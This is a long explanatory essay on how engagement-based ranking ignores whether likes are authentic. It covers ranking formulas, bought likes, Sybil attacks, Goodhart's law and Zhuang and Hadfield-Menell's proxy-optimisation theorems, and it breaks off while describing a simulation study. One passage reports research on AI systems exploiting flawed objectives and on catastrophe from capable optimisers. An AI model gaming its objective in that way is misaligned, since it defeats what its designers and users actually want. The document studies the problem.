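# Proxy metrics that leave out authenticity, and how to test whether a ranking system is blind to it

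## How a ranking score can leave out whether a reaction is real

A recommender system is software that decides which posts, videos or products a person sees on an online platform, and in what order. Facebook's News Feed, YouTube's home page and TikTok's For You page each run on one. Engineers tune these systems to raise numbers they can measure, such as likes, replies and minutes of viewing. These numbers are called proxy metrics because the company optimises them in place of what it really wants, such as people finding their time on the platform worthwhile. The true value is what the designers or users really want, including the parts nobody measures.

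An omitted quality is a property that matters to the true value but is not part of the proxy metric. Authenticity is often one. People can buy likes, followers and views, and software can produce them without a reader. A like from a paid account and a like from a delighted reader can leave the same log entry, and if the tuning uses only that entry, it does not train the system to distinguish them. This problem is related to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to stop being a good measure once people make it a target.

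### How a feed gets its order

Companies keep many details private, but the general design is public. Thorburn, Bengani and Stray (2022), in *How Platform Recommenders Work*, reconstructed it from company posts, employees' papers, journalism and leaked documents. Automated moderation first removes items that break the platform's rules, or flags them for a lower position later. Candidate generation then cuts the remaining pool to about 500 items that might interest the viewer. On YouTube, this step cuts billions of videos to hundreds or thousands, according to Google's *Recommendation systems overview*. A slower, more accurate model scores and sorts those candidates. Finally, a re-ranking step adjusts the list, for example to keep one author from filling it.

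Reactions come in at the scoring step. Engagement is the collective name for recorded reactions to an item: likes, replies, shares, clicks, viewing time. For each candidate a machine-learning model estimates the probability that this viewer will react in each of these ways, and the system multiplies each probability by a weight and adds up the results. Ordering items like this is engagement-based ranking. With the extra terms that real platforms include, the score looks roughly like this:

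$$\text{score}(u,i)=\sum_k w_k\,P_k(u,i)+\sum_j v_j\,q_j(i)$$

Here $u$ is the viewer and $i$ is the item. $P_k(u,i)$ is the predicted probability that $u$ will react to $i$ in way $k$, and $w_k$ is the weight the company gives that reaction. The second sum contains scores $q_j$ that don't depend on the viewer, such as the estimated chance that the item is spam, each with a weight $v_j$. Suppose a like has weight 1 and a comment has weight 10. An item with a 5% chance of a like and a 1% chance of a comment then scores 0.05 + 0.10 = 0.15, and the comment supplies two-thirds of the total though it is less likely. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* explains that Twitter, now X, published a formula with this weighted sum at its core.

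Some platforms replace the fixed sum with a neural network. *Better Feeds* (Moehring, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) describes how engineers first assign a value to each kind of past behaviour by rule, then train the network to predict the value of showing a given item to a given person. The weights are now in the training labels instead of the formula, but the score is still based on recorded behaviour.

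Platforms don't rank on engagement alone. A group of writers in Lawfare, several of whom work on Instagram's policies, make this point and cite recency, metadata and survey answers as other inputs. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024), which drew on a workshop with staff from seven large platforms, reports that a full ranking algorithm often has hundreds of additional terms or adjustments. The item scores it lists include ones that mark content as "inauthentic", so a ranking formula could include authenticity. The list doesn't show whether a given platform uses such a score, or for which kind of authenticity.

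### Real reactions and honest sources

Engagement is authentic when a real person acts on their own interest and nobody has bought, automated or directed the engagement. A click-farm worker who likes whatever the client names is a real person but still produces inauthentic engagement. Some cases are less clear. Moehring and colleagues mention retailers that enter customers in a sweepstake for resharing a post, and it is hard to tell how much such a reshare reflects interest in the post rather than the prize.

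An inauthentic source is an account or page that misleads people about who runs it, regardless of who reacts to its posts. In 2019, a substantial share of the most popular American Facebook pages and groups built around an identity (African American, Christian, Native American) turned out to have administrators outside the United States, mainly in Kosovo and Macedonia. Cunningham and colleagues report that the administrators' main tactic was to repost copied material that already had high engagement rates. This tactic doesn't require fake likes, because real people can enjoy the posts and react to them while being mistaken about who runs the page.

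The reverse also happens. A musician can post under their own name but buy 10,000 plays, so the source is genuine and the play count is false. Checking who runs the page would not catch the musician, and checking the likes might well not catch the Kosovo pages. Bought reactions are the more awkward problem for a scoring formula because they corrupt the numbers it combines, while a hidden operator leaves those numbers accurate.

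### What insensitivity means

A score is insensitive to an omitted quality if it stays the same when only that quality changes. Let $x$ be all the inputs the score uses, and let $a$ be the share of an item's reactions that are authentic. The score $S$ is insensitive to authenticity if $S(x,a)=S(x,a')$ for every pair of values $a$ and $a'$.

Suppose a ranking system scores posts by counting likes. Post A has 1,000 likes, all real, and post B has 600 real likes and 900 bought ones. The system ranks B first, by 1,500 to 1,000, even though A has more real likes. If B's 900 bought likes were real, B would be the more popular post by a wide margin, but its score would still be 1,500. Changing the weight on likes can't separate these two cases, because B has the same number of likes in both.

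Fake engagement spoils a ranking when it is unevenly spread, which it usually will be, since people buy it to get ahead of others. B starts 400 real likes behind A, so buying more than 400 puts it ahead. If A's owner had bought likes in the same proportion as B's, three for every two real ones, the count would be 2,500 to 1,500 and the order would be right again. A system could also restore the right order without discounting bought likes entirely, by counting each one as less than four-ninths of a real like.

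An insensitive score can still track real interest well in ordinary traffic, because most posts with many likes have many real ones. Bought likes also often leave traces, such as a burst of activity from week-old accounts. If the system uses those traces, they are part of $x$, and swapping bought likes for real ones would change the score. Insensitivity therefore depends on both the system and the kind of fake likes, so a platform can be sensitive to crude purchases but insensitive to careful ones.

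### How a fake like reaches someone else's feed

No major feed simply counts likes. The score depends on how likely a particular viewer is to react to a post. Fake reactions can still affect that score because much of the prediction is based on what other accounts did, even though a bot's reaction to a post is no evidence of how this viewer will react.

Fake reactions affect a ranking score most directly through training data. Thorburn and colleagues describe how platforms train their prediction models on past engagement, with accuracy as the objective. Each training example pairs an account and an item with a record of what the account did, and a bought like counts as a positive example. From these examples, the model can learn to expect likes for items with the same author, topic or format. Correctly predicting that a bot will like its client's post even improves the model's accuracy. Real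 viewers who scroll past the post counter this effect by adding negative examples.

Popularity features are cruder and may matter more. Cunningham (2023) writes in *Ranking by Engagement* that in many cases the most important predictors are the user's past rate of engagement with similar content and other users' rate of engagement with the particular item. Anyone with a supply of accounts can raise the second rate, which also starts low. On most platforms, people engage with fewer than 1% of the posts recommended to them, according to Arvind Narayanan's 2023 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms*. Suppose 10,000 people have seen a post and 60 have liked it, a rate of 0.6%. Ninety bought likes, from accounts that each load the post once, would more than double the rate to about 1.5% (150 in 10,090), even though those accounts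 make up less than 1% of the audience.

The least obvious way fake reactions can affect a score is through learned similarity. As Narayanan's essay explains it, the model predicts a viewer's reaction from how similar users reacted to similar posts. Behaviour largely defines both kinds of similarity. Users are similar if they engaged with the same posts, and posts are similar if the same users engaged with them. Modern systems often store this as an embedding, which gives every user and post a point in a space of hundreds or thousands of dimensions, with similar ones close together. Suppose a set of fake accounts spends a month liking popular cooking videos and then likes a client's advertisement for pans. The shared likes move the advertisement closer to the cooking videos, and so to the real people who watch them. Fake accounts that like only their clients' posts would tend to form a separate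 cluster, with less effect on other users.

All of this can begin before the ranking step, because candidate generation often uses a smaller version of the same prediction model. It also matters more than it did when feeds consisted mainly of friends' posts. In *Federal Trade Commission v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2025), the US District Court for the District of Columbia found that Americans now spend only 17% of their Facebook time and 7% of their Instagram time on content from friends. Most of the rest is short video from strangers. The viewer's friendships are little help in choosing those videos, so the system relies more on recorded behaviour. How much a bought like changes a stranger's feed differs from system to system and cannot be determined from a diagram of the pipeline.

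### Why platforms rank by engagement anyway

Ranking systems use engagement partly because it provides feedback on every post within seconds. A company may want loyal users, revenue and perhaps some public good, but those goals don't determine which of 500 posts an algorithm should show someone at a given moment.

Engagement ranking also brings people back. Cunningham reports that in platforms' own experiments, users with engagement-ranked feeds typically show single-digit percentage gains in long-term daily use over users with chronological feeds, and double-digit gains in time spent. Cunningham and colleagues collect public figures from several platforms. When Facebook and Instagram moved some users to a mostly chronological feed in 2020, time spent fell by an average of 20% on Facebook and 10% on Instagram over three months. Users whom Twitter had kept on a chronological feed since 2016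 saw about 38% fewer posts a day. These comparisons don't cleanly isolate the effect of ranking by engagement, because the normal feed's score includes many terms besides predicted engagement and the chronological feed usually keeps some quality filters. The experiments also measured only viewers, so they leave out any effect on the people who post.

Independent evidence supports the same conclusion, but more weakly. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues paid 4,965 American users of X to stay on either the algorithmic or the chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023 (*The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, 2026). Among people who had been using the chronological feed, switching to the algorithmic one raised a survey-based index of engagement by 0.14 standard deviations and made them 5.2 percentage points less likely to cut back their use of X. Switching the other way had no statistically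 significant effect on either measure. The court's opinion reports a much larger effect from a different test, in which users who had Reels, Instagram's short videos, spent almost 50% more time on Instagram than users from whom Meta withheld them. But that test covered a whole new product, including its format, so it is poor evidence about ranking itself.

An advertising business sells its users' time and return visits, and Meta took in $161 billion from advertising in 2024. Cunningham thinks companies care about retention, meaning whether people keep using the service, and treat engagement mostly as a means to it. If so, they have some reason to correct the proxy. Facebook once gave a random group of users a feed ranked with fewer of its quality terms. After a month, most measures of their activity were up, with about 0.4% more posts seen, but after two years they were less active than other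 users. If bought likes fill feeds with dull posts, retention should eventually suffer in the same way.

That correction is slow, though, and depends on someone running the long experiment. Cunningham and colleagues note that the tests used to decide whether to launch a change typically last one or two weeks. Retention also has a gap, because an account that logs in every morning to like things on request counts as a daily user unless the company removes such accounts first.

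### Deleting an account and discounting its likes

Platforms look for fake accounts and delete them, but the ranking is a separate calculation with its own inputs, so deleting the accounts may not correct it. Suppose a platform deletes the accounts behind B's 900 likes ten days after the purchase. B may have spent those ten days near the top of people's feeds, collecting real likes that it would not otherwise have received. Unless the platform also recomputes the popularity figures and retrains the model without the fake examples, some of the purchased advantage can remain after the accounts are gone.

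Discounting can leave the accounts up while giving their likes little or no weight in the ranking. The owners may never find out. B then competes on its 600 real likes.

Another method is to lower B's own score, as with the penalty terms that Thorburn and colleagues describe for items flagged during moderation. The effects can be abrupt. In a simplified simulation in Narayanan's essay, cutting the chance that people see a post by 10% barely changed its reach, but a 20% cut reduced its reach tenfold. If a rival bought the likes to get the author into trouble, penalizing the post would also hurt the author, while discounting the likes would not. The number of fake accounts a company deletes doesn't show whether fake likes affect its ranking, because it could delete millions and still count likes from the ones it missed at full value, or delete very few and ignore their likes when ranking posts.

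## What mathematical models say about a quality left out of the objective

Leaving authenticity out of a score does not by itself make a feed less authentic. Post B overtook post A because its owner bought 900 likes. If nobody could have bought likes, the same formula would have ranked the two posts correctly. Mathematical models help distinguish harmless omissions from harmful ones. Their conclusions follow from their assumptions, so the main uncertainty is whether a real platform meets those assumptions.

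### Why optimising a partial score uses up the rest

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) describes a state of the world as a list of $L$ numbers, $s=(s_1,\dots,s_L)$, one for each attribute that people value. The true value $U(s)$ increases with every attribute. Resources are limited, so a state is feasible only if $C(s)\le 0$. Raising any attribute uses some of these resources and increases $C$. Each attribute $s_i$ has a lower bound $b_i$.

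Nobody can write down $U$ in full, so the designers give the optimiser a proxy that depends on only some of the attributes and increases with each of them. The optimiser then moves through feasible states until the proxy is as high as possible. The model makes no assumption about the optimiser's route.

Theorem 1 is that if this process settles at a state $s^*$, every omitted attribute is at its lower bound there. If some omitted attribute $k$ were still above its bound, lowering it slightly would reduce $C$ and leave some budget unused, without changing the proxy, which does not depend on $k$. Because $C$ is continuous, that budget could be used for a small increase in a measured attribute $j$. The new state would be feasible and have a higher proxy score than $s^*$, so $s^*$ could not have had the highest score.

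Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the model with a content feed whose true value is the sum of four attributes, namely advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The squares of the four can add up to at most 100, a limit that represents users' finite attention and screen space. The example gives no lower bounds, so this calculation assumes they are zero. The total is highest, at 20, when each attribute is 5. If the designers measure only revenue and engagement quality, the optimiser raises those two as far as the limit allows. Each reaches $\sqrt{50}\approx 7.07$, diversity and well-being fall to 0, and the total is 14.14.

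The true value can rise for a long time before the feed reaches that state. Suppose the feed starts with revenue and engagement quality at 1 and the other two at 7, for a total of 16. As the optimiser shifts budget towards the measured pair, the true value climbs to 20, when all four equal 5, and then drops to 14.14. The proxy rises throughout, from 2 to 10 to 14.14. Anyone who compared the two before the true value peaked would have found them rising together.

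### How large the loss can be, and changing the proxy in time

Falling from 16 to 14.14 is a modest loss, but Theorem 2 gives a condition under which the loss has no limit. Ignoring the lower bounds, the set of states that fit the budget and have a true value of at least $u$ must be compact for every $u$. Compact here means closed and bounded, so going far enough in any direction either exceeds the budget or brings the true value below $u$. If the condition holds, then for any incomplete proxy and any $u$, however low, maximising the proxy pushes the true value to $u$ or below, provided that an omitted attribute's lower bound is low enough. The converse also holds, so without compactness the result fails for some proxy.

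Compactness is natural where returns diminish, because trades that were worth making at first eventually become bad ones. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define an attribute's sensitivity as the true value gained per unit of budget spent on it. If sensitivity shrinks towards zero as an attribute grows, and some technical conditions hold, the set is compact.

The feed example does not produce the unlimited loss that the theorem predicts, although Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell present it as meeting the theorem's conditions. The theorem needs a constraint that loosens whenever an attribute falls. The example's constraint is a sum of squares, which loosens only until the attribute reaches zero, because pushing it below zero uses budget again. Even with no lower bounds, the optimiser would leave diversity and well-being at 0, and the total would stay at 14.14. Unlimited loss requires a quality that can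 keep falling indefinitely and free resources as it does. The authentic share of a post's likes cannot fall below zero, so this part of the theory fits it poorly.

Their main remedy is to change the proxy as conditions change. In the example, an attribute's sensitivity is $1/(2s_i)$. At the start this is 0.5 for revenue and engagement quality but only about 0.07 for diversity and well-being, so the designers are right to optimise the first pair. Once all four reach 5, the sensitivities are equal and the designers should stop. Theorem 3 generalises this by showing that small increases in the proxy also increase the true value if the proxy contains the attributes with the highest sensitivity. This holds only if the optimiser never wastes resources and people can revise the proxy before the world has changed much. If the optimiser might waste resources, the only safe policy is to switch it off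 immediately.

Freezing the omitted attributes is also safe, but it may achieve nothing. At the starting point, diversity and well-being take up 98 of the 100 units, and the remaining 2 are already split in the best way between revenue and engagement quality. Combining the two ideas works better, because the process converges to the best state if the designers repeatedly pick the most and least sensitive attributes as the proxy and freeze the others.

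For authenticity, the remedy is to give it weight in the score when fake engagement starts to matter. To notice when that happens, the designers need some measurement of the quality they left out. In *Against Proxy Optimization*, Sven Neth raises this as the main objection to the remedy. Neth argues that choosing the right attributes requires measuring each one and knowing how much it contributes to the true value, and that people use proxies because they cannot do that. Neth thinks it more realistic to stop optimising when things seem to be getting worse, but admits that the damage may be delayed or have other causes. Facebook's two-year test of a feed with fewer quality terms showed such a delay.

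### Better conditions for harm

Neth also argues that compactness is the wrong condition because it is too weak in one way and too strong in another. An example with two features, $x$ and $y$, shows the weakness. The true value is $x+y$, neither feature can go below zero, and the budget is $2^x+2^y\le 20$. The true value is highest, at about 6.64, when both features are about 3.32. If a system optimises only $x$, then $y$ falls to 0 by Theorem 1. This leaves $2^x\le 19$, so $x$ and the true value both end at about 4.25.

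Whether optimising the incomplete proxy is harmful depends on the starting point. It lowers the true value from 6 to 4.25 when the system starts at (3, 3), but raises it from 4 to 4.25 when the system starts at (2, 2), which is better than doing nothing. Compactness holds in both cases, so it doesn't determine whether optimisation is harmful. Theorem 2 shows only that the true value would fall if $y$ could decrease far enough, which isn't possible here.

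The compactness condition is too strong because it excludes every true value function that has a minimum. If value can't fall below some minimum, every state within the budget meets it, and those states extend without limit when the lower bounds are set aside. Neth replaces $x+y$ with an S-shaped function of $x+y$ that always lies between 0 and 1. This function ranks every state exactly as $x+y$ does, and optimising $x$ leads to the same poor result, but compactness fails.

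Neth proposes two replacements. Minimal Balance holds if, in every feasible state with the highest true value, at least one omitted feature is above its lower bound. Optimising the proxy then never reaches the best state. Actual Balance holds if some omitted feature is above its lower bound at the starting point, and every feasible state where that feature is at its lower bound is worse than the starting point. Optimising the proxy then ends in a state worse than the starting point. In the example, Minimal Balance holds from both starting points, but Actual Balance holds only from (3, 3). Actual Balance requires only that people can rank states from better to worse, while compactness can depend on the numbers they attach to those states.

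Some omissions meet neither condition and do no harm. If the true value is $x+2y$, the budget is $x+y\le 5$ and the proxy is $y$ alone, then optimising the proxy gives the best state, because each unit of budget adds more value when it goes to $y$ than to $x$.

For a feed, Actual Balance means that people would prefer their current feed to any feed with no authentic engagement, however many reactions it displayed. Most people surely would. But Theorem 1 describes only the end point of the optimisation process. A platform could optimise for years and stop well short of it, so the theorem does not predict how much fake engagement a given feed contains.

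### Three things that can happen to an omitted quality

The proof of Theorem 1 works only if lowering the omitted attribute frees some budget. If maintaining a quality uses no budget, lowering it frees none, so the optimiser doesn't push it either way and the quality drifts. The pages run from Kosovo and Macedonia come close to this case. If readers react to a copied post in the same way whoever runs the page, ranking by reactions neither favours nor penalises honest pages, and their share of the feed depends on who happens to be posting. The fit is imperfect because copying a post takes less effort than writing one.

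Optimisation reduces a quality left out of the objective when keeping that quality costs extra. Suppose a publisher has $100 to spend on reactions, and the ranking counts them all equally. If earning a real reaction through better work costs 10 cents and buying a fake one costs 2 cents, the publisher can get 1,000 real reactions or 5,000 fake ones. A publisher who wants the highest score therefore buys only fakes. If both kinds cost 10 cents, every mixture would score 1,000, and authenticity could drift in either direction because the score would favour neither kind.

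An omitted quality can also rise with the metric when the two are correlated. Before anyone sold likes, only readers could produce them, so a publisher who wanted more likes had to interest more readers. In the model, this means that no feasible change raised likes without also raising interest. Neth points out that Theorem 1 covers a proxy that shares no attributes with the true value, such as counting likes when only real interest matters. Once someone can raise likes by shifting resources away from real interest, optimisation breaks the correlation that made likes useful.

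A platform can move a quality from one of these cases to another without measuring it perfectly. If the ranking gives fake reactions only a tenth of the weight of real ones, the publisher must pay 20 cents for fakes worth one real reaction, and earning real reactions becomes cheaper. In this example, any weight below one-fifth has the same effect. In practice, the first few hundred real reactions may be cheap and later ones expensive, so some publishers would earn the cheap ones and buy the rest.

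### Goodhart's law and the size of the errors

A score can also mislead simply because people pick the items with the highest scores, even when nobody is trading one attribute for another. The measured score is $M=G+\xi$, where $G$ is the goal and $\xi$ is the difference between the score and the goal. For a like count, $G$ could be the real likes and $\xi$ the bought ones. Items with high scores tend to have both a high $G$ and a high $\xi$, and the effect of stricter selection depends on which of the two grows faster.

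In 1975, the economist Charles Goodhart remarked that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once somebody uses it for control. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms. In regressional Goodhart, selecting for an imperfect measure also selects for its errors. In extremal Goodhart, selection reaches a range where the usual relationship no longer holds, as when most posts with 500 likes earned them but most with 50,000 did not. In causal Goodhart, the person using the measure changes the relationship by acting on it. A feed does this when it shows a post widely and then treats the resulting likes as evidence of the post's appeal. In adversarial Goodhart, other people exploit the measure for their own goals.

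Manheim and Garrabrant say regressional Goodhart is unavoidable, while *Embedded Agency* (2019) calls it the easiest kind to beat, using Bayes' rule. Both positions make sense. Suppose $G$ and $\xi$ are independent and normally distributed, with mean zero and variances 4 and 1. The best estimate of $G$ is then 0.8 times $M$, so a post that scores 10 is probably worth about 8. Multiplying every score by 0.8 corrects the estimates but does not change their order. The correction changes a ranking only if some scores are less reliable than others and the system discounts those more.

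How badly a metric fails when optimized depends mainly on the tail of the discrepancy between the metric and the goal, meaning how quickly very large errors become rare. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) proves this for discrepancies that are independent of the goal. Under a light-tailed normal distribution, extreme errors hardly ever occur. Under a heavy-tailed power law, doubling the size of an error reduces its probability only by a fixed factor, so enormous errors remain possible. If the goal has a light tail and the discrepancy a heavy one, an enormous score is much more likely to come from an enormous error than from an enormous value of the goal.

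Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, sort the outcomes by what happens to the goal as selection becomes stricter:

| Effect | What happens among the top-scoring items | A case that produces it |
|---|---|---|
| None | The score stays informative and the average goal approaches its maximum | Heavy-tailed goal, light-tailed discrepancy |
| Benign | The correlation falls to zero, but the average goal still approaches its maximum | Both normally distributed, with more variance in the goal |
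| Weak | The average goal stays below some level short of its maximum | Light-tailed goal, independent heavy-tailed discrepancy |
| Strong | The average goal falls to its minimum | Light-tailed goal, heavy-tailed discrepancy that is largest where the goal is smallest |

The terms are not yet standard. El-Mhamdi and Hoang call an effect weak when the correlation among the top items is near zero, and strong when that correlation is negative. The normal case that Majka and El-Mhamdi call benign therefore counts as very weak in the earlier paper.

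One of El-Mhamdi and Hoang's cases illustrates the weak effect. The goal is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the discrepancy follows an exponential distribution, with an average of 0.5 for this illustration. Once the threshold is above 1, every item needs some positive discrepancy to pass. Because the discrepancy is exponential, raising the threshold further removes the same fraction of the remaining items at every level of the goal, so the average goal among the survivors stays at about 0.66 however strict the selection becomes.

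The effect is strong only if the discrepancy is related to the goal. In Majka and El-Mhamdi's example, items with a low goal value are the most likely to have a huge discrepancy. With a tail exponent of 3, each doubling of the threshold cuts the average goal value to about a quarter of what it was. A lighter tail on the discrepancy makes the average fall even faster here, so how the discrepancy relates to the goal can matter as much as how large it gets. Bought likes could well follow this pattern, since the owner of a post that nobody likes has the most reason to buy them. This is an extrapolation, because Majka and El-Mhamdi did not model deliberate manipulation of the score.

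Researchers disagree about how often to expect the worst case. Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, argue that strong Goodhart is plausibly the default under heavy optimisation, and that nobody can locate the breaking point in advance. They reason that better outcomes need narrow conditions that real discrepancies are unlikely to satisfy, but they did not measure any real discrepancies. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, observe that most documented cases of AI systems exploiting a flawed objective have been benign. They prove that catastrophe follows under certain conditions if the system is capable enough, and that limiting its capability by the right amount gives valuable results. Both papers are about AI in general. For a feed, a platform could try to measure the distribution of purchased reactions.

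A high overall correlation between a measure and its goal may not make strict selection safe. El-Mhamdi and Hoang derive a rough rule for cases where the discrepancy between the two is heavy-tailed. With a correlation of 0.9, selecting more strictly than the top 49% can be counterproductive. With 0.99 the limit is 14%, and selecting the top 1% safely requires a correlation of 0.99995. A feed selects far more strictly than the top 1%, although it also uses information about the viewer, which the rule does not include.

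### Why rare purchases can fill the top of a ranking

Suppose a platform has a million posts. The owners of 1,000 posts buy 50,000 reactions for each one, and 100 other posts earn about that many from real people. Only 0.1% of all posts have bought reactions, but they make up about 91% of the 1,100 posts with around 50,000 reactions. If a "top posts" page picked 100 posts at random from this group, about nine would have earned their reactions.

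The ratio depends on how many posts reach that level by each route:

$$\text{share bought at the top}=\frac{\text{buyers at that level}}{\text{buyers at that level}+\text{earners at that level}}=\frac{1{,}000}{1{,}000+100}$$

The other 998,900 posts do not affect this result. An auditor who checked 1,000 posts at random would expect to find one buyer and might conclude that the problem was negligible. Checking 100 posts from the top group would turn up about 91 buyers.

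Deleting fake reactions helps, but how much depends on how the deletions are spread across buyers. If the platform catches 90% of the buyers and removes everything they bought, 100 buyers remain beside the 100 earners and make up half the top group. If it catches 99%, their share falls to about 9%. If it instead removes 90% of the reactions from every purchase, each buyer keeps 5,000 and none is anywhere near the top. Both 90% policies delete 45 million of the 50 million fake reactions, so a company report would give the same total for both despite their very different rankings.

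The numbers are invented, and the result would weaken if many more posts earned 50,000 reactions. But buyers choose how many reactions to buy, and they have little reason to pay for a number that leaves their posts unseen. They will tend to buy enough to reach counts that few posts earn on merit.

### When other people supply the imitation

Mathematical models of workplace incentives cover people who respond to a measure. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) models an employer who values several tasks but can measure only some of them. One of its examples is paying teachers by their students' test scores. Critics feared that teachers would neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing to teach what the tests covered.

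Suppose the employer can measure one task perfectly and another not at all. If it is worth having the teacher do both, the best bonus per unit of the measured task is

$$\alpha=B_1-B_2\,\frac{C_{12}}{C_{22}}$$

Here $B_1$ and $B_2$ are the benefits of a little more effort on the measured and unmeasured tasks. $C_{12}$ is how quickly one task gets harder as the teacher puts more effort into the other, and $C_{22}$ is how quickly the unmeasured task gets harder as the teacher puts more effort into it. If the tasks don't interfere, $C_{12}$ is zero and the bonus should equal $B_1$. If both benefits are 1, the bonus should be 0.5 when $C_{12}$ is half of $C_{22}$, and 0 when the tasks compete completely for the same effort. When work on one task makes the other easier, $C_{12}$ is negative and the bonus should be larger than $B_1$.

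Their first proposition gives an extreme version. A home contractor divides attention between something measurable, such as finishing on time, and something unmeasurable, such as care over details, without which the job is worthless. The contractor is willing to do some work for a flat fee and doesn't mind how to divide it, so the homeowner can ask for both. If there is any bonus for finishing on time, the contractor attends only to speed and the job becomes worthless. The best contract is therefore a fixed payment, even if the contractor doesn't mind risk.

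On a platform, exposure is the reward and reactions are the measured output. The closest thing to a fixed wage is a chronological feed, where likes don't affect a post's placement. This removes the reward for buying likes, but also the reward for making something people enjoy, and users spend less time on chronological feeds and return less often. Holmstrom and Milgrom also show that an employer can restrict what workers do instead of weakening their bonuses. A platform could similarly limit how many posts a new account can like.

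Buying likes differs from neglecting an unmeasured task because the buyer forges the measurement. Holmstrom and Milgrom give the example of a ninth-grade teacher in Greenville, South Carolina, who was caught in 1989 giving students answers to a statewide test to get a better performance rating. They note that if workers can waste resources manipulating a measure, the employer should weaken the incentive until the loss from manipulation balances the gain from honest work. How far to weaken it depends on how easy the measure is to manipulate.

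In Manheim and Garrabrant's adversarial case, a regulator selects on $M=G+X$, the goal plus an error, and a manipulator who knows this looks for cases that serve their own purpose and also have a large $X$. The regulator's selection then largely achieves the manipulator's purpose. A seller of likes similarly needs only to push a post high enough for the platform to show it to a million readers. Manheim and Garrabrant compare the effect of rewarding a measure with a story from colonial India, possibly untrue, in which officials offered a bounty for dead cobras and people began breeding them. A ranking that rewards likes can likewise create a market for accounts that exist only to give them. The model outlines the mechanism but does not predict how large such a market would be.

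### Why counting accounts is not counting people

Fake likes are easy to produce in large numbers only if one person can control many accounts. John Douceur of Microsoft Research examined this problem for computer networks with no central authority in his 2002 paper *The Sybil Attack*. He calls an actual participant an entity and the name it presents to others an identity. In a Sybil attack, one entity presents many identities. Douceur proved four results about how hard these attacks are to prevent.

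A network can ask newcomers to prove they are separate by completing a task that uses resources, such as solving a computational puzzle. But anyone with 1,000 times the resources of the weakest legitimate participant can then present 1,000 identities. And unless the network tests every identity at the same time, even a participant with modest resources can create an unlimited number by solving the puzzles one after another on the same computer. Most online services accept new accounts at all hours, so a one-off test at registration slows an attacker down but doesn't limit how many accounts they can eventually create.

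Letting existing members vouch for new ones has similar problems. If a newcomer needs $q$ vouchers, a group of $q$ dishonest members can admit any number of fake identities. Even a single weak attacker can gain many identities if honest members test newcomers at different times. For example, if there are 1,000 honest members and each newcomer needs 10 vouchers, the attacker can approach 100 separate groups of 10 under a different name each time and get 100 identities accepted.

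A social media company is a central authority, so Douceur's impossibility result does not apply to it directly. But the company benefits from this only if it checks that each account belongs to a different person. *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* points out that certification depends on an authority that assigns exactly one identity to each entity, and that Douceur did not explain how to do this. A company that asks only for an email address has not established who is registering. Even a perfect check would miss some inauthentic engagement, because a click-farm worker with one verified account can sell likes from it.

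Another approach is to accept that fake accounts exist and give more weight to accounts with a good reputation. However, according to Traupman's summary of *Sybilproof reputation mechanisms* (Cheng and Friedman, 2005), attackers with fake accounts can in theory exploit any symmetric reputation system, meaning one whose scores depend only on the pattern of connections and not on which account is which.

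A symmetric ranking system, which scores accounts only by their pattern of connections, cannot be completely safe from fake accounts. Suppose an attacker creates a copy of every other account in the network and connects the copies to one another, and to the attacker's own account, exactly as the originals are connected. Swapping the originals with their copies would leave the pattern unchanged, so the system must give each copy the same score as its original. The attacker then controls an account that ties with the most respected one on the network. Copying a whole platform would be far too expensive, so the argument does not show that every attack on a symmetric system is practical.

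A plain like count is symmetric, since each account's like adds one. The popularity features in a ranking model are also symmetric if they count every account equally. The personalised part of a ranking is not symmetric, because it starts from one viewer's history, which a stranger cannot rewrite. Fake accounts can still influence that part through learned similarity.

*Achieving Sybil-Proofness in Distributed Work Systems* (Stannat, Ileri and colleagues, 2021) reports that Cheng and Friedman also proved that some asymmetric systems resist fake accounts. It then works out stricter requirements for networks where members do work for one another. An asymmetric system might start from a few accounts that the company has verified and pass trust outwards along their connections. A thousand fakes that vouch only for each other would then receive no trust. A real newcomer whom no trusted account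 knows would receive none either, so the platform would have to give new users some weight on other grounds, and attackers could try to qualify in the same way.

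## Controlled experiments with simulated feeds and with language models

In a simulated feed, researchers know which accounts are fake and can run the same feed again without them. Outsiders can't do either on a live platform. Simulation is therefore the cleanest way to test whether fake reactions change what a ranking system shows other people, although researchers have to simulate the genuine users as well as the fake ones.

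### From fake ratings to whole feeds

In 2002, Amazon's page for a Christian classic began recommending an unrelated book, and the company found that malicious users had caused it. In an early laboratory study of such manipulation, *Shilling Recommender Systems for Fun and Profit* (2004), Shyong Lam and John Riedl added invented user profiles to real film ratings and measured how much those profiles could promote a chosen film. An algorithm that compared users with one another was easier to manipulate than one that compared films. Later researchers designed profiles to mislead more complex models, a technique they call data poisoning.

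Most of this work tests a single update. The experimenter inserts the profiles, retrains the model and checks whether the target has moved up. But a target can climb a thousand places without appearing in anyone's recommendations, and a real feed keeps updating. People see the target, some react, and their reactions become new training data. Mehta, State and colleagues simulated a whole social network in *Estimating the Impact of Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior on Content Recommendations* to capture this feedback, because platforms don't release the data that would show the real effect.

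### A simulated feed with 40 planted items

*CoSimRec* (Li, Shao and Lyu, 2026) simulates the whole loop and measures what ordinary users are shown. Each main run has 200 simulated accounts and 1,000 items, 40 of which are targets that a group of coordinated accounts tries to promote. The users' tastes and histories come from three public datasets: news clicks (MIND), film ratings (MovieLens) and artist play counts (LastFM).

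Each run lasts 30 steps. At each step, the coordinated accounts interact with the targets, the recommender updates its records, and every ordinary user receives a list of ten items. Some users then click, like, comment or share, and those reactions enter the records too. Li and colleagues repeated this with ten random seeds, which fix a simulation's chance events, and paired each run with one that had the same seed, users, items and recommender but no coordinated activity. The 40 targets stay in the pool in both runs, so the difference between the runs comes from the coordinated accounts and their downstream effects.

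The main measure is the share of places in ordinary users' lists that target items fill:

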